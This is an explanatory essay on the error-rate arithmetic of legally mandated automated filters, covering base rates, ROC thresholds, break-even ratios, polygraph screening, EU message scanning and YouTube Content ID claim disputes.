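# When Mandated Automated Filtering Does More Harm Than Good

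## What do a detector's error rates mean when the harm is rare?

A mandated filter is an automated system that a company runs because the law leaves it little choice. It checks everything that passes through a service, such as uploaded videos, private messages or the actions of a software agent, and blocks, removes or reports whatever it classifies as harmful. The part that classifies each item as harmful or harmless is a detector, which becomes a filter once its output triggers an action. Lawmakers turn to filters because no company could hire enough people to look at everything. But every detector misses some harmful items and flags some harmless ones, and when the harm is rare, the harmless items it flags can far outnumber the harmful ones.

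The best-known filtering mandate comes from copyright law. Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes platforms liable for their users' infringing uploads unless they have made "best efforts" to keep out works that rightsholders have identified. A platform the size of YouTube has no practical way to comply without a filter, though the article doesn't explicitly require one. The EU has also considered an explicit duty to scan for child sexual abuse material. According to Help Net Security's *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal*, a July 2025 draft regulation limited compulsory scanning to images and web addresses, whereas earlier drafts had also covered text and audio.

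The rules for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) are at an earlier stage. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill that two members of the US Congress introduced in September 2026, would have the federal standards agency NIST write standards for watching agents in real time and cutting off their access. Federal agencies and contractors would have to build in these safeguards (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, 2026), but the standards would be voluntary for most other organisations (Sabin, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*, 2026). A second bill would make developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). That could also amount to a mandate if the only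 practical way to avoid liability is to run a monitor, a detector that watches what an agent does.

### Four outcomes

Suppose a messaging service carries a billion messages, and 1,000 of them are harmful. Its detector flags 90% of the harmful messages and 0.1% of the harmless ones. These are invented round numbers, and they produce four groups of messages:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
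| Flagged | 900 | 999,999 | 1,000,899 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 998,999,001 | 998,999,101 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

Most of the subject's terms come from this table. The *base rate* is the share of all checked items that are truly harmful, here one in a million. The first column gives the *detection rate*, the share of harmful items that the detector flags (900 of 1,000, or 90%), and the *miss rate*, the remaining 10%. The second column gives the *false positive rate*, the share of harmless items that the detector flags, here 0.1%. The top row gives *precision*, the share of flagged items that are truly harmful, here 900 of 1,000,899, or about 0.09%.

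Nothing has gone wrong with the detector. Its false positive rate is small, but it applies to almost a billion messages, while the 90% applies to only a thousand. With *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false positive rate, the general formula is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f}$$

A flag from this detector multiplies the odds that a message is harmful by *d*/*f*, which is 900, but this only raises them from one in a million to just under one in a thousand. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about *b* times *d*, or one false flag for every 1.1 million harmless messages.

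Even after a tenfold improvement, an error rate of 0.01% over a billion messages would produce 100,000 false alerts for people to review, a figure from the Internet Society's *Rebuilding Trust* (2024). Those alerts would outnumber the 900 correct flags by more than a hundred to one. The Internet Society also expects error rates to rise as the task gets harder, from recognising known abuse images, to spotting new ones, to judging whether a conversation amounts to grooming.

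A vendor could truthfully advertise the detector in the table as "99.9% accurate". Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, and about 999 million of the billion are. Nearly all of those concern harmless messages that the detector left alone. A program that never flags anything would be even more accurate, at 99.9999%, because it would make only 1,000 mistakes where the detector made 1,000,099. When harm is this rare, overall accuracy is almost exactly 100% minus the false positive rate, so the detection rate could be anything from zero to 100% and the advertised figure would still round to 99.9%.

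People easily fall into what psychologists call the base-rate fallacy, which is judging how likely something is from the evidence at hand while ignoring how common it is. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* illustrates this with a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that detects every case but also flags 1% of healthy people. Someone picked at random who tests positive has only about a 9% chance of being ill, because testing 1,000 people produces about one true positive and ten false ones.

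Police in Wales ran into the same arithmetic in 2017, when they used face recognition on crowds in Cardiff at the final of the Champions League, European football's main club competition. The software scanned about 170,000 faces and flagged 2,470 people as possible matches to a list of persons of interest. Of those flags, 2,297 were wrong. That is a precision of 7% from a false positive rate of only about 1.4%. (The count leaves out anyone on the list who walked past the cameras without setting off an alert, so it gives no detection rate.)

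EU law requires automated checks for terrorists and serious criminals in the passenger records of flights into and out of the Union. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar, 2025) cites an estimate that such a system would wrongly flag 500,000 passengers a year even if it were 99.9% accurate. The 99.9% is an assumption, because the system's real accuracy is secret by law.

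### Thresholds, and ten spies among 10,000 employees

The billion-message table describes a detector at one setting. Most detectors give each item a score and flag those that score above a *threshold*, which someone has to choose. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful items but also flags more harmless ones. Each threshold therefore has its own detection rate and false positive rate, and this pair is called an *operating point*.

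A detector's *ROC curve* (for "receiver operating characteristic") shows every operating point it can reach, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical axis. Random guessing gives a straight diagonal. A better detector's curve bulges towards the top left corner, where it would catch everything harmful and flag nothing harmless. The area under the curve, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1.0 for a perfect detector, is a common overall grade, but people who agree on that grade can still disagree about where on the curve to operate.

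The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) is an early official analysis of this choice for a compulsory screening programme. The council, an arm of the US national academies, was reviewing the lie-detector tests that federal law imposed on employees of the Department of Energy's laboratories, some of which design nuclear weapons. A polygraph records heart rate, breathing and similar signals while an examiner asks questions, and the examiner or a computer program then scores the charts. A polygraph test is very different from a filter on a messaging service, but it has the same four possible outcomes.

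The council imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a test with an area under the curve of 0.90. Its summary compares a sensitive threshold with a strict one, and the full report adds a third threshold between them. The last two columns below are calculated from the counts.

| Threshold set to catch | Spies caught | Spies missed | Loyal employees flagged | Precision | Overall accuracy |
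|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5% | 84% |
| 50% of spies | 5 | 5 | 340 | 1.4% | 97% |
| 20% of spies | 2 | 8 | 39 | 4.9% | 99.5% |

At the sensitive threshold, investigators have to find the eight spies among the 1,606 people who fail the test. At the strict threshold, only 41 people fail, but eight of the ten spies pass and keep their access. Overall accuracy improves all the way down the table, even though the test catches fewer of the spies it is meant to find.

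This calculation was optimistic. The council thought 0.90 was better than polygraphs achieve in practice, and it worried that trained spies could learn to beat the test. It concluded that the polygraph left the department with "an unacceptable choice" between too many loyal people under suspicion and too many spies undetected. It acknowledged that screening might deter some people from spying or prompt confessions, but those benefits depend on what employees believe about the test and would exist to some degree even if the machine were switched off.

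The National Research Council also found that polygraph examiners could make their accuracy look better by calling hard cases "inconclusive" and leaving them out of the count. In four screening studies from the US Defense Department's polygraph institute, the share of inconclusive results ranged from zero to 50%.

A more basic problem was that nobody had settled what the test was meant to detect. Among the first 2,000 people in the Energy Department's programme, 85 showed suspicious responses, and the department cleared all of them after they admitted to minor lapses, such as talking about work at home. If the target was espionage, all 85 were false alarms. Some officials instead counted them as successes and called the programme highly accurate. But officials also told the council that almost everyone with a security clearance has committed some minor lapse, and in that case the test had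 missed most of the other 1,915. An error rate is meaningful only if the harm has a fixed definition, and this also applies to "infringing", "abusive" or "rogue".

### Who gets checked, and how often

The quickest way to improve a detector's precision is to use it on a group where the harm is more common. The National Research Council applied its hypothetical test to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty. At the sensitive threshold, 4,800 fail, and 4,000 of those are guilty, so precision is 83%, compared with 0.5% for the same test when one person in 1,000 is guilty. At that lower base rate, the test produces roughly 200 false alarms for each correct one. The National Research Council puts the figure at 21 when the base rate is one in 100, 1.9 at one in ten, and 0.21 at one in two. Doctors rely on this effect when they test only people with symptoms.

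The same approach raises precision on the billion messages, but it misses more of the harmful ones. Suppose half of the 1,000 harmful messages come from a small set of accounts that other users have already reported, and that these accounts sent 50,000 messages in all. Checking only those accounts gives 450 correct flags and about 50 false ones, which raises precision from 0.09% to 90%. But the service never checks the other 500 harmful messages, so it catches 45% of the total instead of 90%. A company that is legally required to scan every message cannot make this trade-off.

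Narrowing the group tested makes a positive result more believable only if the smaller group contains a higher share of harmful cases. The Energy Department later cut its polygraph programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Testing fewer people means fewer false alarms and less money spent investigating them. But as the National Research Council pointed out about a similar plan at the FBI, it doesn't make a failed test more believable unless spies are more common among the people still tested.

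Repeated checks make it more likely that an innocent person will be flagged. With a false positive rate of 0.1% and independent errors, someone who sends 1,000 innocent messages has a 63% chance of at least one false flag, and after 5,000 messages the chance is above 99%. Likewise, if a monitor with the same error rate checks every step of an AI agent's work, most innocent tasks of 1,000 steps would set off an alarm. In practice errors tend to cluster, because a person whose ordinary messages resemble harmful ones will be flagged repeatedly. Clustering means that fewer people are falsely flagged, but those who are get flagged more often.

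Requiring several signals before acting can greatly reduce false flags. If two detectors with the rates in the billion-message example made their mistakes independently, and the service acted only when both flagged a message, there would be 810 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones. That improvement depends on the detectors' mistakes being independent. Running one detector twice on the same message, for example, mostly repeats the same mistake.

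The false positive rate also depends on whether the signals that count are chosen in advance. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, imagines a system that tracks 1,000 attributes of each person, such as places visited or payments made. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching a suspicious pattern on any one attribute. The chance of matching 15 attributes chosen in advance is about 3 in 10<sup>35</sup>. But if the system flags a match on *any* 15 of the 1,000, it will flag about 226 people in a city of a million innocent people, since the average innocent person matches five by chance.

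Whether a detector is weak depends on the task: its errors must be too frequent given the base rate and the consequences of those errors. The imaginary polygraph is decent evidence against a suspect but nearly worthless for finding a spy in a laboratory, and the message detector goes from hopeless to rather good when the service applies it to reported accounts. Even a detector with very low precision can be worth using. Most fire alarms are false, as Scientific American notes, but people keep them because a false alarm is a small nuisance and a real one saves lives.

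Wernick and colleagues surveyed 1,550 adults in Finland about traveller screening and estimated that respondents would regard a false positive rate of 14.7% as justified for air travel and 9.7% for sea travel. Those rates are about a hundred times higher than the one that yields half a million false flags a year. The researchers suggest that Finns' high trust in their authorities may explain the result, but they also question how well people account for privacy harms to others.

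## At what error rate does a mandatory filter do net harm?

Whether a mandatory filter does net harm depends on its error rates, the base rate, and how much worse a missed harm is than a false alarm, so no single error rate separates useful filters from harmful ones. The detector in the billion-message example raises about 1,111 false alarms for every harmful message it catches. That is far too many if the harmful messages are adverts for fake watches, but well worth accepting if they are bomb threats and each false alarm takes a reviewer ten seconds.

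### The break-even condition

Pick one item at random from everything the filter checks. With *b*, *d* and *f* again standing for the base rate, the detection rate and the false positive rate, the chance that the filter catches a harm here is *b* times *d*. If each catch brings a benefit *B*, the expected benefit is *bdB*. The chance of a false alarm is (1 − *b*)*f*, so if each one costs *C*, the expected cost is (1 − *b*)*fC*. Checking the item also has a running cost *K*, whatever the verdict. (Small letters stand for rates and capitals for amounts.) The net value of the filter per item is

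$$V = b\,d\,B - (1-b)\,f\,C - K$$

Leave *K* out for a moment. The filter then does more good than harm only if

$$\frac{B}{C} > \frac{(1-b)\,f}{b\,d}$$

The right-hand side is the *break-even ratio*, which is how many times worse a missed harm must be than a false alarm for the filter to be worth running. It equals the number of false alarms per correct flag, which for the billion messages is 999,999 divided by 900, or about 1,111. Equivalently, precision must be higher than *C*/(*B* + *C*). Someone who thinks a missed harm is nine times as bad as a false alarm should want at least one flag in ten to be correct.

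A detector with worse error rates can have a lower break-even ratio if it targets something more common. In *The Firm's Bayes Problem*, the blogger wildetruth imagines a bank's money-laundering filter that catches 95% of suspicious transactions and wrongly flags 5% of innocent ones. One transaction in 5,000 is suspicious. A million transactions produce 190 correct flags and 49,990 false ones, a break-even ratio of 263. The filter's false positive rate is fifty times that of the message detector, but the harm it targets is 200 times as common.

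The value of *C* depends on what a flag triggers. If a flag sends the message to a reviewer, at a cost of $1 in the reviewer's time, each catch in the billion-message example has to be worth more than $1,111 for the filter to do net good. If a flag from the same detector locks an innocent person out of an account, at a cost to them of $50, each catch has to be worth more than about $55,600.

*B* is usually smaller than the whole harm, because a catch rarely undoes all of it. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, illustrate this with a 1991 estimate for lead poisoning. A missed case cost $6,159 and a detected case still cost $4,361, so detecting one saved $1,798. A false positive cost $105 more than a correct all-clear, which makes *B*/*C* about 17. The same subtraction applies to filters. A report prevents no harm if the police never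 read it, and blocking one more copy of a widely circulated image prevents less harm than finding the person who made it.

Running costs increase the amount each catch must be worth. If each check costs a hundredth of a cent, checking the billion messages costs $100,000. With false alarms at a dollar each, a catch must then be worth $1,222 instead of $1,111 for the filter to break even. Even a perfect detector, with 1,000 catches and no false alarms, would do net harm if each catch were worth less than $100.

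### The best threshold is a slope on the ROC curve

A filter that passes the break-even test is better than no filter, but another threshold might be better still. The table below illustrates this with the National Research Council's hypothetical polygraph screening of 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. It uses the council's counts to show the net value of each threshold under four opinions about how much worse it is to miss a spy than to put a loyal employee under suspicion. One unit is the harm of wrongly flagging one loyal employee, and running costs are left out.

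| Threshold set to catch | 15 times worse | 50 times worse | 150 times worse | 500 times worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of spies | −1,478 | −1,198 | −398 | **+2,402** |
| 50% of spies | −265 | −90 | **+410** | +2,160 |
| 20% of spies | −9 | **+61** | +261 | +961 |
| No test | **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best option is different in each column. For someone who thinks a missed spy is 15 times as bad as a false alarm, it is to scrap the test, and for someone who says 500, it is to use the most sensitive setting. The choice between two neighbouring thresholds depends on how many more false alarms come with each extra catch. Moving from the middle threshold to the sensitive one catches three more spies and flags 1,258 more loyal people, or 419 for each additional spy. The average at the sensitive threshold is only 200 per spy, which understates the false alarms added to catch the last three.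 At a ratio of 250, the sensitive threshold is better than no test, but the middle one has more than twice the net benefit.

On a smooth ROC curve, the same reasoning applies to very small steps. Lowering the threshold slightly raises the detection rate by a small amount, Δ*d*, and the false positive rate by Δ*f*. The step pays for itself as long as *bB*Δ*d* is larger than (1 − *b*)*C*Δ*f*. At the best threshold the two are equal, so

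$$\text{slope of the ROC curve} = \frac{\Delta d}{\Delta f} = \frac{1-b}{b}\times\frac{C}{B}$$

The break-even condition without *K* uses the same right-hand side, but compares it with *d*/*f*, the slope of a straight line from the bottom left corner of the graph to the operating point. An ordinary ROC curve is steep at first and then flattens. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile until the curve has flattened to the required slope, and the filter remains better than no filter for some distance beyond that point.

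This rule comes from signal detection theory, the study of telling signals from noise, which grew out of work on radar. According to Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, Peterson, Birdsall and Fox derived it in 1954. Their version has separate terms for the benefit of a correct flag and the harm of a miss, which *B* combines here. It also has separate terms for the benefit of passing a harmless item and the harm of flagging one, which are likewise combined here. Swets and colleagues thought the rule should guide diagnostic decisions generally, and complained that hardly anyone knew or used it. They added that a user who cannot estimate each benefit and harm separately needs only their ratio.

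The base rate can greatly change the best threshold. Kaivanto and Steel take a 1971 estimate that missing a case of tuberculosis is 400 times as bad as a false alarm, and apply it to a mediocre test (area under the curve about 0.76) in three places.

| | Cases per 10,000 people | Best detection rate | Best false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5 | 14% | 1.6% |
| Romania | 12 | 40% | 10% |
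| Lusaka province, Zambia | 87 | 96% | 78% |

Every row uses the same test and the same 400-to-one ratio. In the United States, the right setting misses six cases out of seven, even though a miss is 400 times as bad as a false alarm, because the test is too inaccurate to catch more without adding false alarms that do more harm than the extra detections prevent. A law that set one detection rate for every service would run into the same problem, since a dating app and a recipe-sharing platform probably have different base rates.

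### How medicine checks whether a test is worth using

Doctors face this problem when deciding whether to use a new test. Many medical researchers now handle it with *decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006), which compares using the test with treating everyone and treating no one. The method starts from a *threshold probability*, the lowest risk of disease at which treatment is worthwhile. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold of 10%. Nine of those ten biopsies would be unnecessary, so this doctor considers missing a cancer nine times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy.

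The *net benefit* of a test is its share of true positives minus its share of false positives, with the false positives first divided by that ratio of nine. In symbols, it is *bd* − (1 − *b*)*f* × *C*/*B*, which is the break-even formula without *K*, divided by *B*.

*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) uses the example of men whose blood test suggests prostate cancer. About 10% of them have the dangerous kind. A second test catches 40% of those cancers and wrongly flags 10% of the other men. Among 1,000 men, the second test would find 40 dangerous cancers and lead to 90 unnecessary biopsies, while a biopsy for everyone would find all 100 and lead to 900 unnecessary biopsies.

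If a missed cancer counts as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, the second test is worth 40 − 90/9, or 30 cancers found with no unnecessary biopsies, and a biopsy for everyone is worth nothing. But for a patient who thinks a missed cancer is 19 times as bad, a biopsy for everyone is worth about 53 and the test only 35. The test is the best of the three options when the ratio is between 2.25 and 13.5. Below that range it is better to biopsy no one, and above it the test misses so many cancers that it is better to biopsy everyone.

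A decision curve plots these net benefits across a range of threshold probabilities, so the researcher doesn't have to settle on one. Vickers and colleagues insist that researchers first agree which thresholds are reasonable, and then check whether the test has the highest net benefit at all of them. They also account for the burden of the test itself by subtracting a "test harm", which corresponds to *K*, from the net benefit.

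A filter on rare harms should mainly be compared with "treat no one", which here means blocking nothing, because nobody proposes blocking every message, the equivalent of "treat everyone". But where companies already look for the harm voluntarily, the standard is higher, and a mandate has to improve on what they already do.

Suppose the company with the billion messages already runs a voluntary system that recognises only known material. It catches 600 of the 1,000 harmful messages and raises 1,000 false alarms. A new law forces the company to run the full detector, which catches 900 and raises about a million false alarms. The law adds 300 catches and 999,000 false alarms, so its break-even ratio is 3,330, three times the figure for the detector on its own.

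The EU's debate over scanning for child sexual abuse material depends partly on this comparison. An interim regulation adopted in July 2026, after an earlier law had lapsed, keeps voluntary scanning of unencrypted messages lawful until April 2028, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), from the news site anoni.net. In June, Meister's *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (2026) reported that Germany's federal police were still receiving more than 10,000 tips a month and that the lapse had made no difference. So nobody can credit a scanning law with every tip that arrives while it is in force. This doesn't prove that scanning is useless, since some companies may have kept scanning during the lapse, tips can come from users as well as detectors, and a tip doesn't establish a crime.

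### Four ways for a mandate to do net harm

Every ROC curve starts in the bottom left corner, where the detector flags nothing. A company that is free to choose its threshold can choose that point, however bad its detector is, and lose only the running cost *K*. If it can also switch the detector off, it loses nothing. So a weak detector alone doesn't explain how a filter could do serious harm. Either something must prevent the company from flagging so little, or the operator must misjudge the best threshold, or the running costs must outweigh the good the filter does, or people must change their behaviour in response.

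Running costs matter most for small services. Suppose the detector costs a flat $1 million a year. A service with a billion messages a year pays a tenth of a cent per message, while a small forum with a million pays a dollar. If one message in a million is harmful, the forum can expect one harmful message a year. Even if the detector never made a mistake, catching that message would have to be worth at least $1 million to justify the cost.

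The law itself can force a bad choice of threshold. In the polygraph example, if a missed spy is 150 times as bad as a false alarm, an employer free to choose would pick the middle threshold, for a net gain of 410. If a statute required the test to catch 80% of spies, the result would be a net loss of 398. Heavy penalties for misses and none for false alarms push a company the same way, even if the statute sets no figure, because the false alarms harm other people. Takedown laws are the best-studied case.

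A regulator can make this mistake too if it measures only one kind of error. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) analyses when to withdraw an AI system that has started to fail and hand its work to a safer but more expensive fallback. It proves that if the regulator counts only failures, withdrawal always looks at least as good as carrying on, however much the fallback costs. The proof is short and the numerical tests use only synthetic data, but the same reasoning applies to filters. If a regulator counts only missed harms, every lower threshold looks like an improvement until the filter blocks everything.

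Wrong estimates can do as much damage as bad incentives. Suppose well-meaning lawmakers correctly judge a missed harmful message to be 500 times as bad as a false alarm, and believe that one message in 100,000 is harmful. The detector from the billion-message example would then have a break-even ratio of 111, which is below 500, so they require it. If the true base rate is one in a million, the break-even ratio is 1,111. The filter catches 900 harmful messages, which is enough to justify 450,000 false alarms, but it raises a million, so the mandate does net harm.

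These errors can also be hard to notice. A bank that blocks a payment never finds out whether it was criminal, as wildetruth points out, so the bank's own records can't fully correct its estimates. Firms may also have reasons to misstate the figures. In deVadoss's model, a company declares which mix of cases its system will face, and an auditor tests the system on that mix. The company gains by overstating the share of easy cases. Fines based on the real traffic reduce the exaggeration, but under fairly general conditions no finite fine eliminates it. Honest miscalculation happens too. Vickers and colleagues cite a prostate cancer model that did worse than biopsying every man with a suspicious blood test, because it underestimated the risk of cancer.

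### When offenders move and investigators fall behind

The break-even formula treats the number of harmful messages as fixed. But their senders may learn about the filter and move to a service that doesn't scan, while the false alarms continue because innocent users have no reason to leave. The people who follow up the flags may also have less time for other cases.

This example uses the mandate that adds 300 catches and 999,000 false alarms to what the company already did, with a missed harm counted as 5,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The rows below are cumulative, and the quantities are invented.

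| What happens | Extra harms caught or prevented | Value, in false alarms | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes their behaviour | 300 | 1,500,000 | +501,000 |
| Senders of 100 of those messages move to an unscanned service | 200 | 1,000,000 | +1,000 |
| Investigators drop 50 equally serious cases to deal with the flags | 150 | 750,000 | −249,000 |
| Fear of the filter stops 80 harmful messages that nobody would have caught | 230 | 1,150,000 | +151,000 |

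The net effect changes sign twice even though the detector's error rates stay the same. The third row is fair only if *C* excludes investigators' lost work; otherwise it counts that loss twice. Displacement could also mean that the mandate catches fewer offenders than would be caught without it, if the new law drives away people whom the voluntary system used to catch.

Banks give some idea of how much work mandated monitoring can create. In 2017, a sample of large banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed 640,000 reports of suspicious activity, according to a Bank Policy Institute study that wildetruth cites. Law enforcement followed up a median of 4% of the reports. If that share held across the whole sample, about one alert in 625 led to follow-up. This figure measures what investigators did with the alerts, not how many were correct or what the analysts would otherwise have found.

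Deterrence, the last row of the table, may explain a long-running disagreement about mass screening. Statisticians tend to warn that false alarms will swamp such programmes, while the people who run them say that they save lives. wildetruth's *Multiverse Policy Analysis* suggests that both can be right, because statisticians look at how well the test sorts people, while practitioners also see offenders who stay away and suspects who confess. Although a longtime critic of the polygraph, wildetruth finds this argument strongest for the polygraph because it prompts confessions. A filter that works silently in the background has no obvious equivalent. wildetruth also doubts that there is enough evidence to compare these effects across different kinds of screening, so for most filters the lower rows of the table remain guesses.

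### Can anyone weigh rights against costs?

The argument so far assumes that *B* and *C* can be measured on one scale, which many people would dispute. The comparison is between a child whom a filter might save from abuse and a parent whose photo of a sick toddler is shown to a stranger and then to the police. Asking how many such parents equal one such child can seem confused or indecent. Even in medicine, where the stakes are easier to compare, *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* describes the profit from a correct decision and the loss from a wrong one as unknown in most applications.

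A decision rarely requires an exact figure for how much worse a missed harm is than a false alarm. In the billion-message example, people need only decide whether a missed harm is more or less than 1,111 times as bad, and they may agree on that even if they could never agree on a number.

Choosing a filter's threshold implies a ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false alarm, even if the person choosing refuses to state one. An official who uses the polygraph's middle threshold instead of the strict one accepts about 100 false alarms for each extra spy caught, but refuses to accept 419. The official is acting as if a missed spy were between 100 and 419 times as bad as a false alarm, and it would be better to say so openly so that others can object.

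Kaivanto and Steel call this exercise reverse engineering. It recovers the values that would justify a threshold, which may have nothing to do with why anyone chose it. For example, many sciences accept a 5% false positive rate by convention. With a good test (area under the curve 0.92), that is the best setting only if the odds against the hypothesis, multiplied by the harm of a false positive relative to that of a miss, come to 3.63. A convention can persist out of habit without anyone having done that calculation. The implied ratio also depends on the base rate. Lawmakers who require the message detector seem to consider one catch worth more than 1,111 false alarms, or more than 111 if they wrongly believed that harm was ten times as common. We can't tell which from their choice alone.

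Rights-based views go further and reject the trade itself. The philosopher Robert Nozick described rights as "side constraints", limits on what anyone may do to a person, even to prevent a greater number of similar wrongs. Ronald Dworkin called them "trumps" over the general welfare. Someone who holds a strict constraint won't change their mind, however common the harm or good the detector. The implied-ratio reply can't account for this by giving them a very high value for *C*, because anyone with a finite ratio would change their mind at some point.

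The filter's defenders have a better argument if the right in question is a right not to be falsely flagged. Nobody could enforce that right absolutely, because every police force and every court sometimes accuses innocent people. Even the criminal law's traditional defence of the innocent is stated as a ratio. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Read literally, that makes *B*/*C* one tenth, so a court should convict only when it is at least 91% sure. Blackstone was writing about punishment, and a flag that only prompts a human review could justify a much lower standard. Still, anyone who accepts some risk of a false accusation has to decide how much is acceptable, and that depends on *B*/*C*.

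The argument from error rates fails if the search itself is wrong. Someone who objects to a company reading everybody's private messages without grounds for suspicion will object just as much to a detector that never makes a mistake. In the EU, whether to restrict detection to specific targets and require a judge's approval was still unsettled in late November 2026, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning*. In June, Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, described the negotiators' choice as one between letting services scan all users voluntarily and making them scan suspected users. Restricting the search to suspects addresses this objection and, if the suspicion is well founded, also raises the base rate. People who judge a filter by its harms and benefits can therefore support the same rule as those who object to searches without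 suspicion.

Medicine's arithmetic also needs care when applied to filters because it assumes that one person faces both errors. A man deciding whether to have a biopsy weighs his own risk of cancer against his own pain. A filter's false alarms usually harm different people from those its correct catches protect, so nobody is in the patient's position of saying which error they fear more. A filter that does net good may still be unfair to the people it wrongly flags, particularly if it flags the same people repeatedly.

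Someone who believes in strict rights will reject some filters that pass the break-even test, but has no reason to want one whose false alarms and running costs outweigh all the harm it prevents. Passing the test is therefore a minimum requirement for mandating a filter that invades privacy or blocks lawful speech.

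## How often do copyright systems hit lawful material?

Copyright enforcement is a good source of evidence on real error rates because automated systems have handled billions of cases and some of the records are public. Most of the evidence concerns takedown notices, which US law sets out in detail, and YouTube's Content ID, a filter that US law doesn't require. Nobody publishes a false positive rate for either, so researchers rely on disputes, hand-checked samples and test uploads.

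### Notices that the law requires, and a filter that it doesn't

Copyright owners can sue a website that hosts infringing material posted by others. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) protects the website from damages if it follows a procedure called notice and takedown. The owner sends a notice that identifies the work and the infringing copy, and states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised. The website promptly removes the copy. Whoever posted it can send a counter-notice, and the website then restores the material unless the owner goes to court.

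A website may ignore a notice and risk going to court, but few can take that risk, so removing material on notice is close to compulsory. The Act imposes no general duty to monitor for infringement, however, as Seng (2021) points out in *Copyrighting Copywrongs*. Copyright owners do the searching, and the large ones mostly hire firms whose software looks for their titles online and sends notices in bulk. Google, which receives enormous numbers of these notices, also relies on software to process them. Together, the two programs act as a filter in which one company's software detects material and another's removes it.

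YouTube launched Content ID in 2007, the year the media company Viacom sued it for $1 billion. *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, describes how it works. A rightsholder supplies a reference file, such as a song, states where it holds the rights, and chooses whether YouTube should block matching videos, redirect their advertising revenue to the rightsholder or only track their audience. YouTube reduces the file to a digital fingerprint and compares every new upload with it. For music, the system looks first for the same recording and, if it finds none, for the same melody, which can catch cover versions. A match produces a *claim*, and the system automatically applies the rightsholder's choice.

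This goes beyond what the DMCA requires. But in the EU, the same system helps YouTube make the "best efforts" required by Article 17. The EU's top court has upheld that article only for filters that can adequately tell lawful uploads from unlawful ones.

Content ID compares sounds and pictures, so it can correctly match a clip and still flag a lawful use. Fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without a licence, may protect a critic who plays ten seconds of a song to discuss it, but the software can't distinguish that from piracy.

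### What the disputes add up to

YouTube publishes yearly figures on claims and disputes. The figures in the table come from two TorrentFreak news stories, *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* and *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. The last row is a calculation.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Content ID claims | 2.2 billion | 2.5 billion |
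| Share disputed | 0.54% of automated claims | 0.51% of all claims |
| Disputes that ended in the uploader's favour | over 65% | 67.4% |
| Claims given up after a dispute | at least 7.7 million | 8.7 million |

In 2024, uploaders disputed 0.54% of 2.2 billion automated claims. If they won 65% of those disputes, they overturned about 7.7 million claims. This estimate assumes that disputes over automated claims end the same way as disputes in general, which is fairly safe because more than 99% of claims are automated. The later story reports that uploaders won 70% of disputes in 2024, which would raise the total to 8.3 million.

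"Given up" is the right description because no neutral person decides these disputes. The claimant has 30 days to answer. If it releases the claim or lets the time run out, the dispute is resolved in the uploader's favour, according to YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* (2021). If the claimant rejects the dispute, the uploader can appeal, and uploaders who appealed in 2025 won 75% of the time. To contest an appeal, the claimant must send a formal takedown notice. If the uploader contests the notice, YouTube restores the video and leaves the claimant to sue. In 2025, 10,698 claims reached that stage, and fewer than 1% led to a lawsuit.

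The 7.7 million figure is a minimum estimate of wrong claims. It leaves out wrong claims that nobody disputed, those that uploaders stopped disputing after the claimant insisted, and those that uploaders overturned only on appeal.

But the figure is a firm minimum only if the claims that were given up really were wrong, and a claim that lapses unanswered is weak evidence of that. The claimant may have seen its mistake and not replied, or the claim may have been valid but the video earned too little to justify a reply. Lapses could well be the majority. Arnórsson and colleagues cite a small study of 29 disputed claims, in which claimants released eight and let 21 expire. If that split held generally, claimants actively released only about 2.1 million claims in 2024, or 0.1% of the total. Twenty-nine claims are too few to rely on, though, and YouTube's headline figure combines the two outcomes.

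Nor is 0.35% a false positive rate, because it is a share of *claims*, not of *lawful uploads*. It tells us about precision, which would be 99.65% if the abandoned claims were the only wrong ones. Finding the false positive rate would require the number of lawful uploads that YouTube scanned. With a billion of them, 7.7 million wrong claims would mean a rate of about 0.8%, and with ten billion, about 0.08%. (Even that treats each claim as a separate video, although one video can attract several.)

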